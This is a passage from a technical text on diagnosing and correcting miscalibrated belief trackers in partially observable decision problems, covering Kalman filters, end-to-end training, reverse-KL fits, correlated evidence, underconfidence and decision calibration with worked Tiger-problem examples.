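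A tester can vary one condition at a time in stages, such as sensor noise, the kind of user or the length of the episode. Each stage's results should include both average confidence and accuracy, since overconfidence grows when accuracy falls faster than confidence. The tester should fit the temperature or any other correction only to the original data. Refitting it to the changed data would show how well the tracker could do with new labels, which a deployed system usually lacks.

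The label-free tests can reveal problems after deployment. In the Tiger example with less reliable growls, the belief of 0.85 falls to an average of 0.77 after the second growl. Expected movement is 0.060, but uncertainty falls by only 0.006. With enough episodes, a tester could detect the change from the tracker's beliefs alone.

Some changes trigger only one of the tests, or neither. If the growls stay reliable but the tiger is now on the left 80% of the time, the average belief that it is on the left rises from 0.50 to 0.65 after one growl. The regression's constant term would reveal this, but the movement test would not, because the update starts at 0.5. Neither test would detect a sensor that stopped working and left the belief unchanged.

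### Change caused by the policy

A tracker can change the data it receives even if nothing else changes, because the agent acts on the tracker's beliefs and those actions affect what the tracker observes next. For example, a tracker that did well on MultiWOZ's human conversations might later be used in a booking system. If it confidently mistakes "north" for "centre" and the system offers a hotel in the wrong area, the caller has to correct an error that a human operator might never have made. The logged conversations may contain few such corrections, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well the tracker handles its own errors.

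The Tiger problem shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every episode in the test log has exactly three growls. A tracker gives the exact posterior after two growls, but after the third it returns to 0.85 for the side the first growl indicated, ignoring the other two. It is still calibrated at every step on this log, because the first growl is right 85% of the time.

Now this tracker guides an agent that opens a door when the tracker's confidence exceeds 0.95 and otherwise listens again. When the first two growls agree, the tracker reaches 0.97 and the agent opens a door. The agent hears a third growl only when the first two conflict, and in those episodes the first growl is right half the time. The tracker still reports 0.85 confidence, so it is overconfident by 35 percentage points at the third growl. The tracker and the growls have not changed, and splitting the logged results by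 time step would not have revealed the problem.

The exact posterior stays calibrated under every policy, as long as the model of the environment is right and the agent chooses its actions from what the tracker has observed. So if a tracker's calibration changes with the policy while the environment stays the same, the tracker can't be giving the exact posterior.

The most direct test is to let the new tracker guide the agent in a simulator or a supervised trial, record its beliefs and the true states, and compare its calibration there with its calibration on the log. If the two differ, the tester can find out why by running a second tracker alongside it. One tracker guides the agent while the other only updates its beliefs, and then they swap roles. If both become more overconfident when the new tracker guides the agent, the histories it produces are harder to track. If only one does, that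 tracker has a weakness the log didn't expose.

When a live trial is too risky or expensive, reweighting the log can help. The tester weights each logged history by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it:

weight = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | history) / π_log(aₜ | history)

Here π is the probability that a policy gives to the action taken. In the Tiger example, the weight at the third growl is 1 when the first two growls conflict and 0 when they agree, so the weighted log reproduces the 35-point gap. The method needs the old policy's action probabilities, which are rarely available for human operators. It also can't supply histories that the log doesn't contain, and a few large weights can make the result very uncertain.

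Any correction to the tracker changes the histories it receives. Raising the temperature lowers the tracker's confidence, so the agent asks more questions or listens longer, which produces longer histories than those used to fit the temperature. The tester should therefore repeat the live trial on new episodes after each change to the tracker or the policy.

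## Why end-to-end training gives the wrong confidence

End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a tracker together to lower a single loss. This usually makes the tracker's estimates more accurate, but its confidence can still be wrong for several reasons. A network trained on too few episodes may fit chance patterns in them. The loss may not depend on how wide the belief is, or the output layer may be unable to represent the correct belief. The tracker may also count the same evidence twice. These faults show up differently in test results and need different remedies.

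### Too few training episodes

Once a classifier gets all its training answers right, it can always lower its cross-entropy further by becoming more confident. For a yes/no question, let m be the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the other one. The loss on that example is log(1 + exp(−m)), and multiplying every logit by k changes it to

log(1 + exp(−k · m))

The loss falls as k grows whenever m is positive. With m = 2, the confidence is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. Doubling the logits raises the confidence to 0.98 and lowers the loss to 0.018. A training answer that the network gets wrong would limit the growth of k, because the loss on that answer rises with k. But a large network can often fit every training answer, including those that are due to chance.

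Suppose the doors in the Tiger problem come in many colours that have nothing to do with the tiger. A network learns a separate probability for each colour that the growl is correct, and each colour appears in two training episodes, each with one growl. For 74.5% of colours, the two growls are both correct or both misleading, so the network learns a probability of 1 or 0. On new episodes, its answers for those colours are right only 83% of the time. Over all colours, the network's average confidence is 0.87 and its accuracy is 0.745. The exact posterior, which ignores colour, has 0.85 for both.

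In their 2017 calibration paper, Guo and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network from the 1990s had average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. Calibration error grew with depth and width. It also grew when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and when they used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. More weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. They caution that these comparisons don't establish causes.

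One of their training runs shows this mechanism. Late in training, the 110-layer network's log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network was choosing the right answer more often, but its probabilities were getting worse. A tester who saves the most accurate version can therefore end up with one of the most overconfident.

Newer image classifiers don't all follow this pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that several recent families, including Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were both accurate and well calibrated. Model size and the amount of pretraining couldn't fully explain the differences between families, and architecture mattered a lot. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, concludes that researchers don't all agree on how well calibrated modern networks are. The size of a tracker's network is therefore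 a poor guide to its calibration, especially since all these results come from classifiers of single images.

Even a small network can be overconfident. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs to a probability. They generated the data from a logistic model, so the fitted model had exactly the right form, and they used many more examples than weights. The fitted model was still overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5. The gap was roughly proportional to d/n, the number of weights divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data roughly halves it. Their simulation with 100 weights and 2,000 examples showed the same overconfidence.

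The cause is error in the weights. Let w be the true list of weights, ŵ the fitted list, and θ the angle between them when both are drawn as arrows. For inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution, the true frequency of "yes" when the model states a probability p is

frequency(p) = E[σ( (|w| / |ŵ|) · cos θ · logit(p) + |w| · sin θ · Z )]

Here σ converts log-odds to a probability, logit does the reverse, and Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Suppose both arrows have length 2, but noise in the data has turned the fitted one so that cos θ = 0.9. When the model outputs 0.90, the true frequency is about 0.85. Part of the model's log-odds comes from inputs that don't matter, and the model cannot separate that part from the rest. Fitting without a penalty on the weights also tends to make ŵ too long, which adds to the overconfidence.

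The theorem applies only to models fitted without regularisation, and it assumes that the number of weights grows in proportion to the amount of data. If the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, classical theory predicts about equal chances of overconfidence and underconfidence. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different curve for turning sums into probabilities, which makes the fitted model underconfident over part of its range. Overconfidence is therefore the usual result with the logistic curve that most classifiers use, but it isn't mathematically necessary.

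To test for this cause, one can train the same tracker on a quarter, half and all of the episodes, and measure the signed gap on fresh episodes each time. If the gap shrinks steadily as the number of episodes grows, the tracker needs more data or a stronger penalty on its weights. The relevant sample size is closer to the number of episodes than to the number of steps.

Without more data, the tester can stop training when the log loss on held-out episodes is lowest, or train longer and then fit a temperature. In the example with the angle, a temperature of 1.27 lowers a predicted probability of 0.90 to 0.85 and makes the model nearly calibrated. But it doesn't change the angle between the fitted arrow and the true one, so the corrected model still separates likely cases from unlikely ones less well than it could.

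### Losses that leave the scale of uncertainty free

Some losses don't depend on the width of the belief at all. The squared error of a tracker's estimate is the clearest case, and the Kalman filter shows exactly what it leaves undetermined. Let A describe the expected motion and H the relation between state and measurement. Q is the covariance of the process noise, the random part of the motion, and R is the covariance of the measurement noise. In each step, the filter computes

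P⁻ = A P Aᵀ + Q

S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹

P⁺ = (I − K H) P⁻

P is the old covariance, P⁻ is the covariance after the prediction step, and P⁺ is the covariance after the correction step. S is the covariance of the predicted measurement. The gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement:

new estimate = predicted estimate + K · (measurement − predicted measurement)

If P, Q and R are all multiplied by the same positive number c, the first two equations give c times the old P⁻ and S. In the gain, the c in P⁻ cancels the 1/c in S⁻¹, so K doesn't change. The new estimate therefore stays the same, while P⁺ becomes c times as large. The next step starts with a covariance that is again c times the old one, so the same result holds at every later step of the episode.

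| Predicted variance | Measurement noise variance | Gain | Estimate moves, if the measurement is 8 above the prediction | Stated variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.0075 |

The filters in the two rows make identical estimates, but the stated standard deviation in the second row is ten times smaller. Training on squared error can't distinguish them, so the scale of the stated uncertainty depends on incidental choices such as the starting values of Q and R. Fixing the initial covariance constrains the scale a little, because the gain in the first few steps then depends on the size of R relative to that covariance. This constraint weakens as the initial covariance has less effect on later steps.

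The derivation also holds for the extended Kalman filter, which approximates nonlinear motion with tangents at the current estimate. The scaling doesn't change the estimate, so the tangents stay the same. The derivation isn't exact for filters that spread sample points according to the covariance, because the scaling changes where they sample the nonlinear function.

Smoothers have the same gap. A smoother estimates a whole trajectory from all the measurements, including later ones. Yi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Factor Graph Optimization for Learning Smoothers*, trained smoothers end to end on the squared error of the estimated trajectory. Their smoother finds the trajectory that minimises

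Σᵢ rᵢᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ rᵢ

where each rᵢ is a mismatch with a measurement or with the expected motion, and Σᵢ is its noise covariance. Multiplying every Σᵢ by c divides the whole sum by c and leaves the best trajectory where it was. Only the ratios between the covariances affect the squared error.

Those ratios can be useful without accurately describing the noise. When Yi and colleagues fitted a sensor's noise separately, its predicted uncertainty during occlusions matched the typical size of its errors, which are limited by the edges of the image. End-to-end training gave much higher uncertainty, so the smoother ignored the camera whenever another object hid the target. In a task that estimates a car's motion from video, a smoother had a position error of 0.167 metres per metre travelled when it used noise values learned inside a filter, compared with 0.146 when it used values learned inside the smoother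 itself. Noise values learned end to end therefore depend partly on the estimator used in training, and a tester shouldn't treat them as measurements of the sensor.

Likelihood training, which minimises the log loss of the true state, restores the scale. Suppose a tracker of n quantities has the right estimates and covariances that are right except for their scale. Multiplying the covariances by c changes its expected log loss to

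½ · (n · log c + NEES / c) + constant

where NEES is the average normalised estimation error squared before the change. The minimum is at c = NEES / n, which is exactly the factor that makes the new average equal n. If the true variance is 0.75, the filter that states 0.0075 has an average NEES of 100 instead of 1, and its expected log loss is about 47 higher than it should be.

The same formula gives a simple correction for a filter already trained on squared error. The tester measures the average NEES on held-out episodes, divides it by n, and multiplies all the covariances by the result. The estimates don't change. If coverage then matches the stated level at 50%, 80% and 95%, the scale was the problem. Any mismatch that remains at some levels, or in some directions or situations, has another cause.

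Training on reward leaves an even larger gap. A policy can compensate for any distortion of the belief, as long as different beliefs remain different. In Tiger, suppose one agent reads the exact posterior and opens a door when its confidence exceeds 0.95. It listens again at 0.85 and opens a door at 0.97. A second agent reads the double-counting tracker and uses a threshold of 0.98, so it listens again at 0.97 and opens a door at 0.999. The two agents do the same thing after every sequence of growls and earn the same reward. Training the tracker and policy together on reward therefore does not favor the correct probabilities.

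Reward doesn't train a network to preserve distinctions between beliefs that lead to the same best action. If an agent would open the door whether its belief is 0.97 or 0.999, the network can merge the two without losing reward. To get usable probabilities from such a network, the designer can add the log loss of the true state to the training objective, or freeze the network and train a probe on it. A tester can check whether reward depends on confidence by sharpening the belief with a fixed temperature and retraining only the policy. If the reward recovers completely, it isn't evidence that the original belief was calibrated.

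### Squared error and likelihood in trained filters

Kloss and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these training choices. They built differentiable filters, which are Bayes filters that let gradients pass back through every prediction and correction step. A neural network turns camera images into measurements, and the filter also learns its motion model and noise values. They tested an extended Kalman filter, two Kalman filters that use sample points, and a particle filter.

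Kloss and colleagues simulated the task of following a red disc that other discs often hid. Training on log loss gave much better log loss, while training on squared error gave the smallest tracking errors and the most precise sensor networks. Training on an even mixture of the two didn't improve log loss over the first method or tracking error over the second. The choice of loss is therefore a trade-off, at least on this task, and they recommend log loss when the uncertainty matters.

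On real video from a moving car, taken from the standard driving dataset KITTI, training changed only the noise values and left the rest of the filter fixed. The images reveal the car's speed and rate of turn but not its absolute position, so errors in position build up. These results are for the extended Kalman filter. "Varying" means that the noise can depend on the image or the state.

| How the filter got its noise values | Tracking error | Log loss |
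|---|---|---|
| Set by hand from the average errors of the separate models | 9.67 | 304.4 |
| Trained separately, constant | 9.65 | 139.6 |
| Trained separately, varying | 10.53 | 107.7 |
| Trained through the filter, constant | 9.70 | 39.5 |
| Trained through the filter, varying | 9.68 | 38.0 |

With constant noise, the tracking error was nearly the same for all three methods, but the log loss fell by a factor of almost eight from the hand-set filter to the end-to-end one. Kloss and colleagues attribute the poor results to overconfidence, saying that the hand-set filter greatly underestimated its uncertainty and that separate training only partly corrected this. If the hand-set and end-to-end beliefs differed only in scale, and the end-to-end scale were right, the hand-set filter's standard deviations would be about ten times too small. Differences in the shape of the covariance probably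 explain some of the drop too.

Noise values taken from measured errors probably make the filter so overconfident because the errors persist. If a sensor network reads the speed slightly too high on one stretch of road, it will probably do so again in the next image. Each noise value can be right for a single step while the filter's belief after 100 steps is far too narrow. The experiment doesn't isolate this explanation. Training through the filter can compensate for such errors because the loss includes their accumulated effect.

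A filter needs long enough training sequences to learn the right confidence. On the driving task, the tracking error of the extended filter and of one sample-point filter stopped improving once training sequences reached about five steps, but their log loss kept falling up to 25 steps, the longest tested. With two-step sequences, the sample-point filter's log loss was about 2,000. A designer who chooses the sequence length by tracking error alone could therefore choose one that is too short and get an overconfident filter.

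Kloss and colleagues also tested which parts benefit from end-to-end training. They trained the parts separately, then trained some or all of them further through the filter. For the extended Kalman filter, adjusting only the noise values lowered the log loss from 130 to 51. Adjusting only the sensor and motion models raised it to 160, and adjusting everything lowered it to 58. These results favor training the sensor and motion models separately, then tuning the noise through the complete filter.

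The particle filter's log loss changed much less, from 103 with hand-set noise to 75 with learned constant noise. It isn't comparable with the others, because the researchers computed it by placing a Gaussian of fixed width around each particle. The fixed width keeps the measured belief from becoming very narrow, so it can hide overconfidence.

Filter structure helps with accuracy, but its effect on confidence depends on the task. On the same driving task, an LSTM, a recurrent network without the structure of a filter, had a log loss of 1,765, while the filters trained entirely from scratch scored between 50 and 82. The LSTM also tracked the car about half as accurately. On a task in which a robot pushes an object across a table, the LSTM's tracking error was almost twice the extended filter's. Its log loss was still close, at 35 compared with 34, apparently because it had learned a wider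 belief to match its larger errors.

One further recording shows that these gains do little to protect a filter on unfamiliar data. Including a motorway drive at much higher speed raised the extended filter's average log loss from 62 over ten recordings to 339 over eleven, so the motorway recording alone must have had a log loss of about 3,100.

### Beliefs that the tracker can't represent

A tracker can only output distributions of the kind its designer chose. Many learned trackers use a Gaussian with a separate variance for each quantity and no correlations. If the errors in two quantities are correlated, as errors in a robot's position and heading often are, the tracker can't represent the true distribution, and the training objective determines which aspects of it the tracker gets wrong.

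Trackers that learn without seeing the true state often use variational training. The network learns a model of the environment together with a belief q, and training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the observations. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Flow-based Recurrent Belief State Learning for POMDPs*, prove that the gap between this bound and the actual log probability is the sum over time of

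KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(s) − log p(s)]

where p is the true belief. This is called the reverse KL divergence, because the average is over q instead of p. It becomes very large when q gives probability to states that p almost excludes, but it penalises q much less for leaving out states that p allows. A restricted q therefore tends to be too narrow.

Suppose p is a Gaussian over two quantities, each with variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If q has independent variances d₁ and d₂ and the same mean, then up to a constant

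KL(q ‖ p) = ½ · ( (d₁ + d₂) / (1 − ρ²) − log d₁ − log d₂ )

Setting the derivative with respect to d₁ to zero gives d₁ = 1 − ρ², and d₂ is the same. This is the variance that one quantity would have if the other were known exactly. With a correlation of 0.9, each variance is 0.19, which is 19% of the true variance. A stated 95% interval for either quantity then contains the truth 61% of the time.

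Training on the log loss of the true state averages over p instead and gives a different answer.

| Quantity | True variance | Independent Gaussians, reverse KL | Independent Gaussians, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either quantity alone | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Their sum | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Their difference | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |

The reverse KL fit underestimates the variance of each quantity. It gives the sum a tenth of its true variance and the difference almost twice its true variance. Its average NEES is 10.5 instead of 2. The log-loss fit has the right variance for each quantity and an average NEES of exactly 2, but it is still overconfident about the sum and very underconfident about the difference. Checking the sum and the difference separately reveals the errors in both fits.

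Chen and colleagues address this with a normalising flow, a series of invertible transformations that turn a simple Gaussian into a more complex distribution while keeping its density computable. In principle, the kind of flow they use can approximate any belief as closely as desired. They tested it on partly written digits, where several completions are possible, and report that its predictions were varied, less blurred and less prone to mixing different digits. They also report better performance on control tasks. These results support using the more flexible belief to model possible futures, but the experiments didn't test its calibration.

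Trackers that use simple distributions can still be well calibrated. In *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025) trained trackers variationally on three maintenance problems. For a bridge with five possible conditions, they could compute the exact posterior, and after a few rounds of training the tracker's cross-entropy came close to the exact posterior's. In a problem with continuous quantities, the tracker used a Gaussian belief, and its reliability diagram stayed near the diagonal. The random parts of that environment were also Gaussian, so a Gaussian belief may have approximated the exact posterior well.

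The tracker did less well on a simulation built from a decade of Swiss railway data. Its loss was 1.28, compared with 0.89 for the exact posterior, and it correctly identified the second of four track conditions in 48% of cases, compared with 88%. The environment produced extreme measurements more often than a normal distribution would, but the tracker's observation model used a truncated normal distribution. Such a model can treat an ordinary outlier as very strong evidence. The tracker's belief was worse than the exact posterior, but these results don't establish whether it was overconfident. The harder learning problem could also explain the difference.

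Constant noise values are the same kind of restriction. In the disc task, the extended Kalman filter with constant measurement noise learned a standard deviation of 25.4 for every image. When Kloss and colleagues let the noise vary with the image, the filter learned 0.9 for a fully visible disc and 29.3 for a hidden one, and the tracking error fell from 16.2 to 8.8. The constant value had been far too high for clear images. In the pushing task, where the robot's arm sometimes hid the object, varying the measurement noise lowered the extended filter's log loss from 127 to 33 but hardly changed the position error.

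A rank test can distinguish a restricted belief from a wrong model of the environment. The tester samples hidden states and observations from the tracker's own learned model, then runs the tracker on those observations. The learned model is correct by construction for these data, so if the ranks still collect at both ends, the belief is too narrow for that model. If the ranks are flat on the simulated data but not on real data, the learned model is probably wrong. This works only for trackers with a model that can generate observations.

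### Repeated evidence

A Bayes filter multiplies the belief by one factor per observation, which is correct only if the observations are independent given the hidden state. Consecutive camera frames often violate this condition because they share the same glare, shadow or calibration error. If every pair of n measurement errors has correlation ρ, a filter that assumes independence understates the variance of their average by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, as with correlated test steps. With ten measurements and a correlation of 0.5, the stated variance is 5.5 times too small. As n grows, the stated variance approaches zero, but the true variance never falls below ρ times the variance of a single error, so the overconfidence gets worse with every observation.

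The same thing can happen in Tiger if the second growl is sometimes an echo of the first. Suppose it is an echo half the time and the listener can't tell when. Two growls from the left then justify a belief of 0.90, but a tracker that treats them as independent still gives 0.97. If the second growl is always an echo, two growls justify only 0.85, and the tracker reaches 0.97 by counting the first growl twice.

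A recurrent network trained on complete episodes can learn to discount repeated evidence if it sees enough examples of it. Counting repeated evidence as if it were new is more likely when a designer trains a network on single observations and then multiplies its outputs together inside a filter. A network that is calibrated on single frames can therefore be miscalibrated after 50 frames.

The tester can find this fault by plotting the signed gap against the number of observations and checking whether successive measurement errors correlate. When a Kalman filter's model is right, the differences between predicted and actual measurements are uncorrelated over time. The tester can also give the tracker only every tenth frame. If its accuracy barely falls and its overconfidence largely disappears, most of the omitted frames carried little new evidence. The best remedy is to add the shared error,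 such as a sensor's constant offset, to the hidden state so that the filter can estimate it. Increasing the filter's assumed measurement noise is simpler, but the right increase depends on how many frames the tracker receives.

### A tracker's own actions as evidence

A tracker trained on another agent's recorded actions and observations can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this a delusion and attributes it to confounders, which are hidden facts that influenced both the recorded actions and the observations.

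Suppose a Tiger expert can see through the doors and first steps towards the safe door 90% of the time. A tracker trained on the expert's episodes learns that a step to the left means a 90% chance that the tiger is on the right, and it is perfectly calibrated on those episodes. Now suppose the same network controls an agent that can't see through the doors. Its belief starts at 0.5, so it imitates the expert by choosing a direction at random, and steps left. It then treats this step as the expert's and raises its belief that the tiger is on the right to 0.9. The agent has heard no growl, and the tiger is on the right in only half of such cases.

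The correct update treats the agent's own action as an intervention. The action may change the state and may affect the next observation, but the choice of action carries no information about the hidden state beyond what the agent already had. The action therefore appears only inside T and O in the update from the first section, not as separate evidence.

If the expert had heard only the growls the tracker heard, the expert's steps would have contained no extra information, and this problem wouldn't arise. *Shaking the foundations* notes that many practical domains may be free of significant delusions for this reason. Dialogue could be more exposed, because a human operator who recorded a booking may have known the caller's history. A tracker that learned from that operator's replies might then become more certain about the caller's wishes after the system's own reply.

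The fault doesn't show up in the recordings, so the deciding test uses actions that don't come from the network. The tester picks an action at random, inserts it into the history, and reads the belief before any new observation arrives. If the action can't change the hidden state, the belief shouldn't change either. As a remedy, *Shaking the foundations* proposes letting the network act during training while a teacher indicates the right action in each situation. The network learns actions from the teacher and observations from what happens.

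### Causes of underconfidence

Several remedies for overconfidence make a tracker underconfident when it doesn't need them. With label smoothing, a sign of this is that confidence never rises above some value such as 0.95, even in cases where the tracker is always right.

Averaging can make a group of calibrated trackers underconfident. Suppose two Tiger trackers each hear a separate growl and give the exact posterior for it. If both growls come from the left, each tracker gives the left door 0.85, and so does the average, but the two growls together justify 0.97. If the growls conflict, the average is 0.5, which is correct. Over all cases, the average has a confidence of 0.76 and an accuracy of 85%, so it is underconfident by 9 percentage points.

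A temperature of 0.5 corrects this average exactly, because it changes 0.85 to 0.97 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. A tester should fit the temperature after averaging, because a temperature that is right for each member can be wrong for the average. Comparing the members' signed gaps with the average's gap shows whether averaging caused the problem. If every member is calibrated and only the average is underconfident, flattening the predictions further would increase the underconfidence.

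Filters can become underconfident by learning too much process noise. Kloss and colleagues observed this in all their filters when they trained on squared error alone. They also describe earlier research in which a particle filter trained end to end overestimated its process noise, while a separately trained noise model came close to the true value. More process noise widens a filter's belief, but it also makes a Kalman filter follow new measurements more closely, which helps when its motion model is poor, and makes a particle filter explore more widely.

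For example, suppose a position changes at random with variance 1 per step and the sensor's noise variance is 2. A filter with the right values settles at a gain of 0.5 and an error variance of 1. If the filter has instead learned a variance of 4 per step, its gain settles at 0.73. It is then a little less accurate, with an actual error variance of 1.23, and also underconfident, because its stated variance is 1.46.

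Learned process noise can also compensate for problems unrelated to the motion. In the disc task, the filters learned higher process noise near the centre of the image, although the true noise in position was the same everywhere. Kloss and colleagues think this happened because other discs hid the target more often there. Comparing the learned noise with the scatter of true states from step to step reveals such compensation, and retraining the noise values on log loss usually reduces the excess width.

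### From symptom to cause

More than one cause can affect the same tracker, and their effects can cancel. For example, a filter may have an acceptable average NEES even though it counts correlated frames as independent and has learned too much process noise. The tests below therefore change one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on fresh episodes rises during training while accuracy holds or improves | Too few episodes | Train on a quarter, half and all of the episodes; the signed gap should shrink |
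| Accurate estimates, but coverage is too low or too high at every level | A loss that leaves the scale free | Multiply all covariances by average NEES / n from held-out data; coverage should then be right at every level |
| High reward, but poor probabilities | Training on reward alone | Sharpen the belief and retrain only the policy; the reward should recover |
| Calibrated on short episodes, overconfident on long ones | Training sequences too short | Retrain on longer sequences and compare log loss on long episodes |
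| Too narrow for some combinations of quantities, too wide for others | A belief without correlations | Run a rank test on data from the tracker's own model, then refit with a more flexible belief |
| Too cautious with clear observations, or too confident with poor ones | Constant noise values | Let the noise depend on the observation and compare log loss |
| Overconfidence grows with the number of observations | Correlated observations counted as independent | Check whether successive measurement errors correlate, then give the tracker fewer frames |
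| Calibrated on recordings, but more certain after its own actions | Actions read as evidence | Insert a random action and read the belief before the next observation |
| Confidence stops at a fixed ceiling | Smoothed targets | Retrain without smoothing |
| Calibrated members, underconfident average | Averaging | Fit a temperature to the average; it should be below 1 |
| Belief too wide, with more process noise than the true states show | Training on squared error | Retrain only the noise values on log loss |

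## What wrong confidence does to decisions

A wrong probability does harm only when it changes an action. If a booking system would reserve the same hotel at a confidence of 0.85 as at 0.97, overconfidence of that size makes no difference to the caller. The harm depends on both the tracker's error and the rule that turns beliefs into actions, so an experiment that changes both at once can't isolate the benefit of better calibration.

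### Thresholds in the Tiger problem

Consider a Tiger episode that ends when the agent opens a door, and add up the rewards (−1 per growl, 10 for the safe door, −100 for the tiger's) without discounting. The agent listens until one side is ahead by k growls, then opens the other door. The probability that this door is safe is

P = rᵏ / (1 + rᵏ), with r = 0.85 / 0.15

Each growl moves the count towards the tiger's true side by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 on average. The count ends k ahead on the true side with probability P and k ahead on the other side with probability 1 − P. The average number of growls is therefore k(2P − 1) / 0.7, and

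expected reward = 10P − 100(1 − P) − k(2P − 1) / 0.7

| Lead before opening | Exact posterior | Wrong doors | Average growls | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 15% | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 | above 0.999 | 0.003% | 8.6 | 1.4 |

A lead of three is best. Waiting for a fourth costs about 1.5 in extra listening and saves only about 0.5 in wrong doors.

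Most agents act when the tracker's confidence passes a threshold, so an error in the confidence changes how much evidence they wait for. The half-counting tracker, which takes the square root of the odds, needs twice the lead in the evidence that the exact posterior needs to reach the same confidence, and the double-counting tracker needs half.

| Tracker | Lead at threshold 0.95 | Reward | Lead at threshold 0.99 | Reward |
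|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2 | 4.0 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Double-counting | 1 | −7.5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Half-counting | 4 | 4.2 | 6 | 1.4 |

The same double-counting error causes a loss of 11.5 at one threshold and 1.2 at the other. A calibration score can't predict this difference, because the tracker is the same in both columns.

### Whether underconfidence is the safer error

Many researchers regard underconfidence as the safer error, and Hermans and colleagues prefer inference methods that err in that direction. In Tiger, an agent with an underconfident tracker waits for more evidence, so it opens fewer wrong doors than one with an overconfident tracker at either threshold, but it doesn't always earn more.

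At a threshold of 0.95, the half-counting tracker even does slightly better than the exact posterior, because the threshold is too low for these payoffs and the tracker's underconfidence happens to compensate. At 0.99, which suits the exact posterior, underconfidence reduces the payoff by more than three times as much as overconfidence does.

The comparison also depends on the payoffs. Suppose the penalty for opening the wrong door is 10 instead of 100 and the threshold is 0.95. The exact posterior then yields 6.7, the double-counting tracker 6.0 and the half-counting tracker 4.3. Underconfidence is the less harmful error when wrong actions do great harm and delay does little, which may be true of a surgical robot but not of a telephone system whose callers hang up if kept waiting.

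A flatter belief doesn't always make an agent more cautious. With two doors, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other, but when the dangerous outcome is one small region among many possibilities, flattening the belief can move probability out of that region. Satellite operators face this problem when they estimate the risk that two objects will collide. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) discusses it under the name probability dilution, in which poorer tracking data lead to a lower calculated probability of collision.

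Suppose a satellite and another object will collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate is that they will miss by 100 metres. If the estimate has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 70 metres in each of two directions, the probability of collision is about 0.37%. With a standard deviation of 1,000 metres, it is about 0.005%. An operator who moves the satellite whenever the probability exceeds 0.01% would move it in the first case but not the second. If a tracker gave a standard deviation of 1,000 metres when the actual value was 70, it would be underconfident about the position, and the operator would leave the satellite on course.

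The same drop occurs when the data really are that poor and the calculation is correct. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) concludes that no single probability threshold detects impending collisions with consistent reliability. To find out whether a tracker errs on the safe side, a tester should therefore count the dangers the agent missed rather than infer safety from the width of the belief.

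### Decision calibration

In these examples, only errors that change an action or its predicted cost matter. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turned this idea into a formal definition. Let ℓ(s, a) be the loss from action a when the true state is s, and let δ be a rule that chooses an action from a belief b. A system is decision calibrated for a set of losses and rules if, for every pair with the same actions,

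E[ℓ(ŝ, δ(b))] = E[ℓ(s, δ(b))]

Here ŝ is a state drawn at random from the belief and s is the true state. The left side is the average loss expected under the beliefs, which a user can calculate without knowing the true state. The right side is the user's actual average loss.

The double-counting tracker fails this test in Tiger. After one growl, its belief of 0.97 implies that opening a door will earn 6.7 on average, but the true average is −6.5. With the exact posterior, the implied and true averages are both −6.5.

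Decision calibration has two consequences for a user whose loss belongs to the chosen set. The user's predicted loss is right on average, and the rule that looks best for that loss is at least as good as any rule designed for another loss in the set. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the older kinds of calibration are special cases:

- Top-answer calibration covers users who either give the top answer or abstain, where a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining has a fixed cost.
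- Per-class calibration covers certain yes/no decisions about one answer at a time.
- Full-distribution calibration covers every possible loss.

A Tiger agent that can only open the door it believes is more likely to be safe or leave with zero reward is an answer-or-abstain user. It should open the door when its confidence exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91. Top-answer calibration is enough to make its predicted reward correct.

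Other decisions need more than a calibrated top answer. The booking tracker described earlier has one, but it always gives 0.6 to restaurant, 0.3 to hotel and 0.1 to taxi, when callers want a taxi 30% of the time. Suppose reserving a taxi in advance means a loss of 1, and not having one when the caller wants it means a loss of 5. The expected loss from not reserving is 0.5 under the tracker's belief, so the system doesn't reserve. Its average loss is then 1.5, more than the 1 it would have lost by reserving.

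The amount of data needed to test every possible loss can grow exponentially with the number of answers. Zhao and colleagues show that if users choose among a limited number of actions, this amount grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and answers. They also give a method for correcting a trained classifier and report that it leads to better decisions than existing corrections on skin-lesion images and ImageNet. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) finds that with two actions, decision calibration is computationally inefficient even though it needs only a moderate amount of data.

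Testing is much easier when the tester has one known policy. At each decision, the tester records the reward the belief predicts for the chosen action, then compares the average prediction with the average reward received. A gap shows that the tracker's error affects the rewards predicted for this policy, even if the policy would have chosen the same actions with a correct belief.

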